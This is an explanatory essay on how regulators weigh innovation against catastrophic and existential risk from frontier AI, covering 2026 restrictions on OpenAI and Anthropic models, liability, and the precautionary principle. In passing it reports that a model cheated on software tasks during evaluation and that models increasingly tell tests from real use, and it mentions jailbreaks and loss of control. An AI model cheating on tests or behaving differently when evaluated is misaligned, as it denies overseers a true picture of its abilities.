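# Freedom and limits in AI development: how regulators weigh the common good and existential risk

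## What regulators weigh when they limit AI

Regulating advanced AI largely means deciding whether to let a company release a new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) or press the company to hold it back. Release brings benefits soon, in areas such as software, research and medicine, and most of them are easy to picture. The harms are uncertain, and some could be very large. A regulator cannot simply order the company to remove the harmful capabilities, because a model that finds security flaws for a bank's engineers can find the same flaws for a thief.

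In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model only to a small set of partners that the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos model and that officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards. OpenAI agreed but said it did not like the arrangement. After about two weeks of further testing and meetings, it announced a general launch for 9 July. A source told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved the launch, but a White House official said that nobody needed or gave permission and that such decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

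The Commerce Department had already gone further with Anthropic. On 12 June it barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that customers were already using. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, as Fortune (2026) reported. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The government later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*.

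### Developing, releasing and sharing

Talk of "freedom" in AI covers at least three separate permissions, and a rule can restrict one while leaving the others alone.

The freedom to develop is the freedom to train a model and use it inside the company. Laboratories, their researchers and their investors benefit directly, while most other people benefit only if the company releases something. Very few organisations can afford to develop models at the frontier. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A limit on development therefore restricts a handful of rich companies, but it also takes effect earliest, since it can stop a capability from existing at all.

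The freedom to release a model means being allowed to offer it to outsiders, usually through a website or a paid connection to the company's computers. This is how the company earns its revenue. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argued that government-controlled access keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses and "cyber defenders", the people who find and patch security holes before attackers reach them. OpenAI sells the model, so its complaint was partly about its own lost sales. Its point about defenders is still serious, although a limited preview can give defenders access without admitting attackers.

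Investors and users also have a stake in release. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, calling the government's intervention "hugely bearish", and notes that Chinese rivals might not face the same limits on their speed. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 releases, found that frontier companies have sometimes launched models late in the European Union and Britain, or not at all.

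Sharing a model's weights goes much further than releasing the model. The weights are the numbers that make a model work, and the developer of an open-weight model publishes them for anyone to download, run and change. This benefits researchers, as well as firms and countries that could never afford to train such a model themselves. But the developer cannot recall the model once its weights are published. Bengio and colleagues add that users can remove its safeguards more easily and can run it where nobody is monitoring them. By contrast, a developer can shut off a hosted model, as happened in June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received the order at 5:21 in the afternoon and had disabled both models by late that night.

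In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The company also urged federal pauses on AI training, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). By delaying, Anthropic gave up some of its own freedom to release models. A federal pause would limit the freedom to develop them, and it would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which is a reason to read the proposal with some care.

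### Who bears the harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the dangers of AI by whether they come from malicious use, malfunction, or the side effects of wide adoption. A regulator deciding how strict to be also needs to know who would suffer and whether they could recover.

Some harms fall on individuals. Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, and a chatbot can give someone bad advice about an illness. The harm can be terrible, but the victim can complain or sue, and a regulator can in principle count the cases and tighten the rules. However, Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common these abuses are, although they are well documented.

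Other harms fall on shared institutions, such as hospital computer networks, elections, or the junior jobs where beginners learn a profession. Bengio and colleagues report early signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing. No applicant could trace a missing job to a particular model, so lawsuits are a weak remedy. The European Union's AI Act can cover such harms because its definition of "systemic risk", quoted in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), includes negative effects on "the society as a whole". The worry about GPT-5.6 is mostly of this kind, since security officials feared what spies, criminals and rogue insiders might do to the systems everyone depends on.

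Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. After such an event, compensation would be meaningless and regulators could not revise the rules and try again. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and other prominent figures signed a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, a think-tank essay from the same year, took the statement seriously while arguing for light regulation overall. It argued that even a small chance of extinction deserves attention, and cited the $150 million a year that NASA was spending to find and track large asteroids. One feared route is "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. On evidence published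 before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ones.

### Known risk and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between "risk", which people can measure, and "uncertainty", which they cannot.

Insurance shows what measurable risk looks like. In a simple insurer's model, which Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, take as their starting point, the total loss over a period is

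Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

where N is the number of accidents in the period and each Z is the cost of one accident. An insurer with decades of claims can estimate how often accidents happen and how their costs vary, and can set a premium. New medicines are not so different. A drug regulator may not know how often a pill will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how to test for it, and clinical trials can supply the frequency.

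The same sum is hard to do for an AI-assisted biological weapon, because no record exists from which to estimate N, and Z could be anything from a failed plot to a pandemic. This is deep uncertainty, in which people can name the possible outcomes but cannot agree on their probabilities. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses the term more broadly to include disagreement about how a system works and about how much each outcome matters, both of which are common in AI policy.

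Carpenter and colleagues think the difficulty goes deeper, because analysts cannot list everything that might go wrong. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. They propose a repeated exercise in which one team writes detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates their odds and costs. The US terrorism-insurance programme has done something similar, asking insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb carrying 15,000 curies of caesium-137 at a named street corner in Atlanta. Exercises like this move events out of the unimagined group, but the odds still rest on judgement, and Carpenter and colleagues concede that the method cannot eliminate the ambiguity.

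Testing also helps, by showing what a particular model can do. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version, on the browsers Chromium and Firefox. The model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, which left it below the level OpenAI calls "Critical". OpenAI added that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. Test results may also be misleading. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Sol cheated on software tasks at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, the Center for AI Safety reported. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

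Even a good estimate of risk depends on which event is counted as the harm. Suppose a chatbot causes serious harm in one conversation out of ten million. The danger in any single conversation is negligible, but if the chatbot holds a hundred million conversations a day, it will cause about ten such harms in that time. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) makes the general point that the same system can look safe under one definition of the harmful event and dangerous under another.

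### False alarm and missed danger

A regulator who does not know whether something is harmful can make two kinds of error. They can restrict it when it is harmless, which is a false alarm (a type I error in statistics), or allow it when it is harmful, which is a missed danger (a type II error). Unless the evidence improves, reducing one kind of error will increase the other.

A choice that looks technical can involve the same trade-off. Suppose researchers can only estimate that the chance of some harm is between one in a million and one in a thousand. An official who uses the higher figure deliberately overestimates the danger and will restrict more harmless systems, while using the lower figure spares companies needless rules but lets more harmful systems through. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* describes both practices, and officials cannot choose between them on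 statistics alone.

The CSIS essay said that obsession with risk at the expense of innovation was "just as important to avoid as failing to regulate". This is a strong claim, even though it sounds balanced, and whether it holds depends on how much harm each error would do in the case at hand.

Anthropic believed the government issued the June order because it was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that such a strict standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government's letter gave no specifics against which to check the claim. The company still said the state should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear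 legal process.

The later lifting of the restrictions does not prove that Anthropic was right. When officials hold a model back, nothing happens whether or not the model was dangerous, so they seldom discover a false alarm. Regulators therefore have trouble learning whether they are too strict, although releasing a model can show them a danger they missed.

Waiting for better evidence can make a technology harder to control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A *Position Paper* (2025) on AI and fundamental rights quotes his description of a technology's early stage, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". The harms appear only as people build the technology into their work and institutions, and by the time they are plain, too much depends on the technology for a government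 to change its course easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks* calls this a tension between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control.

Legislatures also move slowly, which scholars call the "pacing problem", and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) argues that this makes the dilemma worse. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same dilemma, which they call an "evidence dilemma", and add that an early rule may fail to work and still remain in force.

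How long an AI model stays easy to control depends on how it is released. A company can switch off a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did, though this causes more disruption as more businesses rely on the model. An open-weight model stops being easy to control on the day it is published.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He advised keeping technologies flexible and mistakes small, so that society could correct course as it learned. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 fits that advice fairly well. But trial and error depends on errors being survivable and on small ones coming before large ones. Existential risk may meet neither condition.

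### The choice in numbers

A small table makes the choice easier to discuss. Its invented units measure, on a single scale, everything good or bad that follows from the decision.

| | The model is safe | The model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release it | +10 | −1,000 |
| Hold it back | 0 | 0 |

Holding back a model scores 0 in both columns because the model then does no good or harm. The lower left cell is a false alarm, in which the regulator holds back a safe model and society forgoes a gain of 10. The upper right cell is a missed danger, with a loss of 1,000. On these figures a missed danger is far worse than a false alarm, but someone who thinks AI will cure major diseases could fairly object that 10 is too low, and someone worried about extinction could say the same of 1,000.

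The table also omits a limited preview, which falls somewhere between its two rows. If a foreign rival soon releases a similar model, holding back no longer guarantees 0, since the harm may happen anyway. Most importantly, the table omits the probability that the model is dangerous, and under deep uncertainty nobody can supply a figure that everyone accepts.

There are four main views on how regulators should decide when to limit AI. Those who put freedom first would allow release by default and act against harm once someone has shown it. Advocates of precaution would permit or require protection before the science is settled. A third group would compare the expected gains and losses of each option. Defenders of the common good would ask whether a release supports the shared conditions in which all members of a community can flourish. These groups disagree about how much is known about the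 size of the risk, what delay would achieve, whether developers should publish the weights of capable models, and who may stop a model.

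## The case for freedom first

Permissionless innovation is the usual name for the freedom-first policy of allowing new technology by default. Its best-known advocate is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he applied the policy to AI and argued that the law should treat innovation as innocent until proven guilty. The rival default is the precautionary principle, which lets officials act before science has established a serious harm.

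Under permissionless innovation, courts can still award damages and agencies can still recall products. Thierer also accepts the toughest precautionary controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb", and he thinks autonomous weapons already qualify. Read literally, the "or" would let a catastrophic harm qualify even if it were improbable, which concedes a good deal to people worried about extinction. But Thierer also insists that critics must prove a risk by weighing costs against benefits, and he expects the vast majority of AI systems to need no such controls.

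In 2004, Max More, a philosopher and co-founder of the Extropy Institute, wrote a more detailed set of rules called *The Proactionary Principle*. It places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. Under these rules, regulators should deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones and treat man-made risks on the same basis as natural ones. They should consider a restriction only if the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable. A 2005 revision added a trigger that would make officials revisit each decision later.

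More's rules can conflict when the possible loss is enormous. He tells regulators to prefer the measure with the highest "expectation value", which they calculate by multiplying each harm by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people comes to eight million deaths on average. Yet one in a thousand may fall short of the "significant probability" that More requires before regulators consider acting. This conflict seldom arises with his own examples, pesticides and modified crops.

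Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, defend a similar "innovation principle". They hold that most innovations do good and pose little risk, so governments should encourage them. The libertarian Cato Institute has applied the same outlook to AI policy. Huddleston (2026) argues in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* that society can manage the risks without shutting innovation down. Frazier (2026) proposes in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* that new governance be limited to clear market failures and cases where legal uncertainty is holding back important work. Londoño (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any federal bill should be light-touch.

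### What regulators cannot know

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge". A central planner cannot gather it all, because much of it concerns local circumstances that keep changing. Markets still use it, because each person acts on what they know and others respond to the resulting prices.

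Bronwyn Howell, a scholar of regulation at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), makes a related argument by comparing AI models with medicines in the interview *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024). A drug company knows who will take its pill and roughly which doses to test, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not know what other firms will build with it. A regulator who demands proof of safety may therefore not know what to ask for.

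In AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), Howell describes a rule that went wrong. It required a man with a flag to walk in front of each motor car. Lawmakers had seen runaway horses and carriages hurt people, and assumed cars needed the same restraint. But a car was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians also learned to watch for the flag, so they were unprepared for fast cars once the rule ended. Howell therefore prefers rules for particular applications of AI to a general law for AI models.

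Forecasting has a poor record too. Winter and Bullock, who treat Thierer's view as one option among several in *Radical Optionality*, note that forecasters underestimated solar power for over a decade while the industry grew by about 25% a year. Thierer adds that precautionary rules can target imaginary dangers and can also miss real ones, because some faults appear only when a technology is in use.

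Hayek's argument is weaker for frontier models than for a national economy. A few laboratories train these models and hold the test results, so officials can ask for those results. Even the Cato Institute, in its commentary on the White House's 2026 framework for AI legislation, supported giving security agencies enough technical capacity to understand what frontier models can do.

If officials cannot foresee what a model will do, its developer often cannot either. The case for releasing it anyway also depends on people noticing mistakes in time to correct them. Thierer acknowledges this, quoting the writer Virginia Postrel's description of mistakes as "the correctable by-products of experimentation". This description fits most faults in a customer-service chatbot.

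### Benefits that never appear

When a regulator blocks a useful product, the people it would have helped rarely find out. Thierer calls these losses "unseen costs" and thinks they are the main defect of precaution. Officials get blamed for disasters they allowed, but rarely for cures that were never developed because of their decisions.

More complains that regulators treat the natural state of things as harmless. Disease and hunger already kill people, so delaying a technology that might reduce them has victims too. Kevin Kelly also argues on his blog, The Technium, that inaction has penalties, though they may become visible only over time. Rules can also stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated.

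The harm a restriction does depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose a medical model would save 10,000 lives a year. A permanent ban would mean 10,000 avoidable deaths every year, while a six-week delay would mean about 1,150 in total. That is still a terrible loss if the alarm proves false, but it is far smaller than losing the technology altogether. More's examples of what precaution would have denied us, such as chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays, are good arguments against bans but much weaker ones against a few weeks of testing.

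### Rules that protect large firms

Complying with regulation costs money, and large companies can afford it more easily than small ones. Howell fears that the cost of AI rules will leave only firms with "very big bank rolls" in the market. She also suspects that this suits regulators, because rich companies could pay for any damage, as "a de facto insurance fund". The public would then lose the work of students and hobbyists, who, in her view, produce much of the innovation.

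Marar (2026) warns in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* that costs could add up if every American state writes its own AI rules. Thierer told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that Congress should set one national policy, and that small-business innovation was among the things at stake. Londoño (2026) accepts in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state rules.

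These are good reasons to prefer one set of rules to fifty, but they give little reason to oppose a single federal rule for frontier models. A $5 million compliance bill would add 1% to the cost of a $500 million model but would bankrupt a start-up with $3 million in the bank. Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by exempting smaller developers. Large developers have mixed interests, since rules burden their smaller rivals but also delay their own products.

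### Liberty as a right

The case so far rests on consequences, and a regulator could answer it by showing that a particular restriction does more good than harm. Some defenders of freedom also think that people have a right to inquire, build and publish, and that the state therefore needs a strong justification even for a restriction that would be useful on balance.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case for freedom in *On Liberty* (1859). Under his harm principle, society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, and the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. A regulator who followed it could not ban an AI companion merely because it was bad for the lonely adults who used it. But Mill thought "a definite risk of damage" to other people was enough to justify legal control, so his principle is a weak argument against regulating a model that could help someone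 attack a hospital.

Mill opposed banning poisons, which could be used for murder, because people also had legitimate reasons to buy them. He was willing to make sellers label the bottle and record the buyer's name, address and stated purpose. A modern equivalent would be checking who wants access to a model's most dangerous capabilities. Mill also regarded trade as a social act and defended free trade on separate grounds, so *On Liberty* offers less support to a company selling a model than to a person expressing an opinion.

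American courts have protected some computer code as free speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government classed such programs as munitions and required a licence. A federal court held in 1996 that source code was speech. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. The full appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so *Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests.

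Another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), also held that the Constitution protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court accepted that code was speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. These cases make it hard for officials to require licenses for AI research papers or source code because of the ideas in them, but still allow regulation of what a running system does. Model weights are a harder case because people don't read their billions of numbers to learn ideas.

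Montana's "right to compute" law, passed in 2025, protects the private ownership and use of computing resources for lawful purposes. Any state restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest, so a Montana agency would struggle to cap the number of chips a company may own based on a vague worry. The state can still punish fraud committed with a computer, and the same law requires risk-management policies where AI controls critical infrastructure. The law does not bind the federal government, so it would not have protected a company from an order like the one Anthropic received in June.

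Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint". Article 52 allows limits on this freedom if they are set out in law, necessary and proportionate, and leave the essence of the right intact. The EU would have great difficulty defending a ban on all research into neural networks, but it could much more easily defend a rule requiring dangerous experiments to take place in secure laboratories, or companies to test a model before they sell it.

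These rights all allow a government to stop serious harm to other people. They mostly require it to give reasons and choose a narrower rule, so they matter most against sweeping measures. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman argue that a bill with an open-ended pause on AI development and prison terms of up to 20 years would be an unprecedented expansion of government power over technology and speech. Even someone who thinks AI is very dangerous can worry about who would hold such powers.

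### What would take the place of prior limits

If officials do not check products in advance, something else has to make companies careful. Thierer and Howell rely heavily on liability, which lets victims of a harmful product sue its maker. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. According to More, courts scale liability to the risk a company could have foreseen. He compares precaution to an injunction that nobody had to argue for in court.

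Pethokoukis and Howell point out that laws on negligence and defective products already cover AI. Howell also cites a Stanford count of 123 incidents of AI causing harm in 2023, which she considers tiny compared with the number of uses. The comparison is unreliable because many harms may go unreported. Regulators can also learn very little about rare disasters from a low count of ordinary accidents.

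The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have less faith in lawsuits, because victims may be unable to prove what caused their loss and fear of being sued can discourage useful work. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They agree with Thierer that people can seldom identify the risks before a system is in use. They therefore favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage and recover from it.

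A model asked to write a polite email cannot detect whether the email is part of a fraud, but an email filter can detect the suspicious link and block the message, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor would strengthen such defences and help defenders to use AI themselves. They also support incident reporting, protection for whistle-blowers and transparency requirements for developers. These measures would give the state a larger role than Thierer's approach, which Winter and Bullock describe as enforcing existing law and encouraging industry to regulate itself.

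Resilience works best when defenders have time. Slow adoption helps with harms that spread as businesses adopt AI, such as job losses. It helps less with crime, because a gang can use a new model on the day it appears, long before the hospitals it attacks have updated their computers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some measures they favour, such as making models widely available, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They accept this risk because they think such a system is unlikely to arrive in the way others fear.

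### A loss no firm could pay

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Let *p* be the chance of an accident, *L* the loss it would cause and *A* everything the company owns. Then:

expected harm = *p* × *L*

expected payment = *p* × (the smaller of *L* and *A*)

Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected payment is only $500 million. If it considers only its own money, it will refuse to spend $1 billion on a precaution that would remove the danger, even though the precaution is worth ten times that to everyone else. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is most severe for extinction, after which the company would pay nothing.

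The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024) that courts award punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the victim's actual loss, when a company causes a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the disaster it had risked while it still had the money.

In the example above, the expected payment falls $9.5 billion short of the expected harm. If the same carelessness would on average cause two smaller accidents, a court could close the gap by adding $4.75 billion to the damages for each. But the court would have to estimate the odds and size of a disaster that never happened, and people disagree about both. The US Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional.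 If the court added nine times the ordinary damages, each smaller accident would need to have caused more than $500 million of damage for the award to reach $4.75 billion. The scheme also deters nothing if the catastrophe happens before any smaller accident.

Another proposed fix is compulsory insurance, which Weil supports alongside punitive damages. Insurers would inspect a company's safety practices and charge careless developers more. But an insurer's capital is finite too, and nobody has a claims history for AI catastrophes. Compulsory insurance for American nuclear reactors still leaves the worst losses with the public. Operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a common pool after a large accident, but Congress capped their liability beyond that. Compulsory insurance also poses a problem for someone who puts freedom first, because if a company cannot release a model without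 insurance, an insurer can block the release by refusing to cover it.

### The record of past precaution

Thierer's side can point to damage done by caution. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors within 14 months. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examines what followed, using monthly records from 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014.

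Power companies replaced nuclear energy with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose most in regions that had depended on reactors. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region but only 15% in Chugoku, which had barely used nuclear power. The researchers used these differences to separate the effect of prices from other changes after the earthquake. They found that a 10% price rise cut household electricity use by about 3%. They also found that each extra hour below freezing raised the death rate more when electricity was expensive. Most Japanese homes heat with electricity, so some people were presumably keeping their homes colder to save money.

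Neidell and colleagues estimate that higher prices caused 1,280 deaths in those cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate nationwide would mean more than 4,500 deaths. By comparison, they cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and an estimate of 1,232 from the evacuation.

This is strong evidence that a safety measure can kill people, but the comparison with Fukushima proves less than it seems to. The reactors were closed after the accident, so the deaths from closing them should be compared with those in any future accidents that the closures prevented, which the study does not estimate. The abstract of an early version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), stated that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The revised abstract omits this, though the paper still makes the comparison. The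 evacuation, however, was partly a precaution, so counting its victims as deaths from the accident understates the deaths caused by caution.

The European Environment Agency published a very different account in 2013, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics said governments had regulated something harmless. They found only four false alarms, which they defined as cases where regulators had acted and later science gave "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the suspected risk did not exist.

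One was the American swine flu campaign of 1976. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu and one died. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and planned to spend $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and the campaign led to some deaths. The other three were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, the reluctance of US regulators to allow food irradiation, and the planting of extra maize in 1971 to guard against a crop disease that did not return.

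About a third of the 88 cases that critics had offered as false alarms turned out to be real dangers, acid rain among them, which is embarrassing for those critics. But four out of 88 doesn't measure how often regulators raise false alarms, because Hansen and Tickner drew their list from critics' complaints, most of them in a few books. They also counted none of the cases where the science was still unsettled, another third of the list, as false alarms. The agency has a stake in the matter too, because it is a body of the European Union, whose treaties contain the precautionary principle.

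Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm also leaves out most of the harm that Neidell and colleagues measured. They classify cases where a safety measure creates a new danger separately, as "risk-risk trade-offs". The Japanese shutdown would not count as a false alarm even if it killed all 4,500 of those people, because the danger from reactors was real. Both works can therefore be right, since regulators may seldom act against imaginary dangers and still do great damage when they act against real ones.

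The two sides disagree more directly about nuclear power in the United States. Thierer cites the writer J. Storrs Hall, who blames regulation for stopping the industry from learning and improving. Hansen and Tickner reply that the decline began before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. By September 1974 power companies had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors by a year or more, and 14 months later they had deferred 122. Hansen and Tickner attribute this mainly to high borrowing costs and weak demand for electricity. Regulation may have added to construction costs, but the evidence doesn't support blaming the decline on a single cause.

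### From bounded hazards to unbounded ones

All these cases involved bounded hazards, in which the worst outcome left most people alive and able to change the rules. Some of their lessons still apply to AI. A regulator who restricts one model should ask what its users will turn to instead, as Japan's power companies turned to coal and gas. Each rule should also have a review date.

The record of past warnings is much less useful for deciding how much risk of extinction to accept. It can show how often warnings were mistaken, but not how much humanity would lose if a warning about extinction were right. The fact that no technology has ended humanity so far is not reassuring either, because nobody would be left to record it if one had.

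*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that human extinction would be new, but argues that major technologies have always destroyed what people thought of as their world. To a tribe of hunter-gatherers, farming might have looked like an existential risk. This is a useful reminder that people can mistake the end of their way of life for the end of everything. But farmers had descendants who could enjoy the benefits of farming and repair some of its damage, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do either.

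Governments have options between freedom and a total ban. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, objects that More's writing on AI implies a choice between stopping advanced AI and rushing to get its benefits. A government could leave most AI alone and still require tests, or a limited preview, for the few models that might do irreversible damage. Thierer's own exception for catastrophic harms seems to allow this. The remaining disagreement is about who must show that a model belongs in the exception. Thierer gives that job to the critics. They can use tests to show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they cannot wait for a catastrophe to prove that the model would cause one, as a drug trial can wait for liver damage to appear.

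## The case for precaution

Supporters of precaution would let regulators restrict an AI model on evidence short of proof when the harm could be severe and proof might not come until the harm occurs. Some would make the developer prove that the model is safe. They think Thierer asks too much in such cases by requiring critics to prove that a model is dangerous before officials restrict it.

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. West Germany adopted an early form, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the 1970s, and the idea later spread to treaties on the sea, the climate and genetically modified crops. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) mentions variations in at least 14 international documents. These versions differ so much that a person can sensibly support one and reject another.

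### Harm, evidence and action

The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in "Formulating the Precautionary Principle" (2002) that versions of the principle share a structure. Each specifies how bad the possible harm must be, how much evidence regulators need, and what action should follow. For example, an AI rule might make a developer keep a model off the market if tests suggest that it could help someone kill thousands of people. Changing any one of these elements can make a mild rule drastic.

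Three well-known texts state the precautionary principle differently. Governments adopted the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. Scientists, officials, lawyers and activists wrote the Wingspread statement at a meeting in Wisconsin in 1998. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how the EU's executive intended to use the principle.

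| | Harm | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Governments may not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions, and make the activity's proponent carry the burden of proof |
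| European Commission | Effects that may breach the level of protection the EU has chosen | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Proportionate measures, open to review |

The Rio Declaration states a weak version of the precautionary principle. It says governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay action, but a minister can still refuse a measure that he or she thinks costs too much. Sunstein calls weak versions a truism, since people buy smoke alarms without waiting for proof of a fire. He still thinks they are useful against companies that demand unambiguous evidence of harm before accepting any rule.

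The Wingspread statement is much stronger. It covers any harm, leaves out cost, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature was even stricter. It said that where people do not fully understand the possible adverse effects, "the activities should not proceed". Applied to AI, this rule would stop every frontier model, because nobody fully understands their effects.

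The Commission took a middle position. It wanted officials to start with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible and to compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. The response could be as mild as funding research or warning the public, but the Commission accepted that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. It noted that European law already treats medicines, pesticides and food additives as hazardous until their makers show otherwise. For other products, it was willing to shift the burden of proof to the makers case by case, but not as a general rule.

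The action can also vary in strength while the harm and the evidence stay the same. Sunstein borrows a classification from the legal scholar Richard Stewart that applies easily to AI. The mildest version would allow regulators to act under uncertainty. A stricter one would add a margin of safety, such as by limiting a model's access to laboratory equipment well before the point at which tests found danger. A regulator could also demand the best available safeguards, or prohibit the model unless its developer shows that it poses "no appreciable risk". People who argue about "the precautionary principle" in AI often mean different versions of it.

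### More than a hypothesis

How little evidence is enough? The EU's courts have answered this in some detail, in a dispute about pig and poultry feed.

Farmers used to give animals small doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, which represents the governments of the member states, banned four of these drugs as feed additives. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people, and that related medicines would then stop working in hospitals. Nobody had proved that this happened. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, one of the four drugs, challenged the ban in court.

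In *Pfizer* (T-13/99), the Court of First Instance held in 2002 that regulators did not need conclusive evidence but could not rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" (quoted in Segnana, 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*). They had to obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed. Elected authorities could then decide how much risk society should accept.

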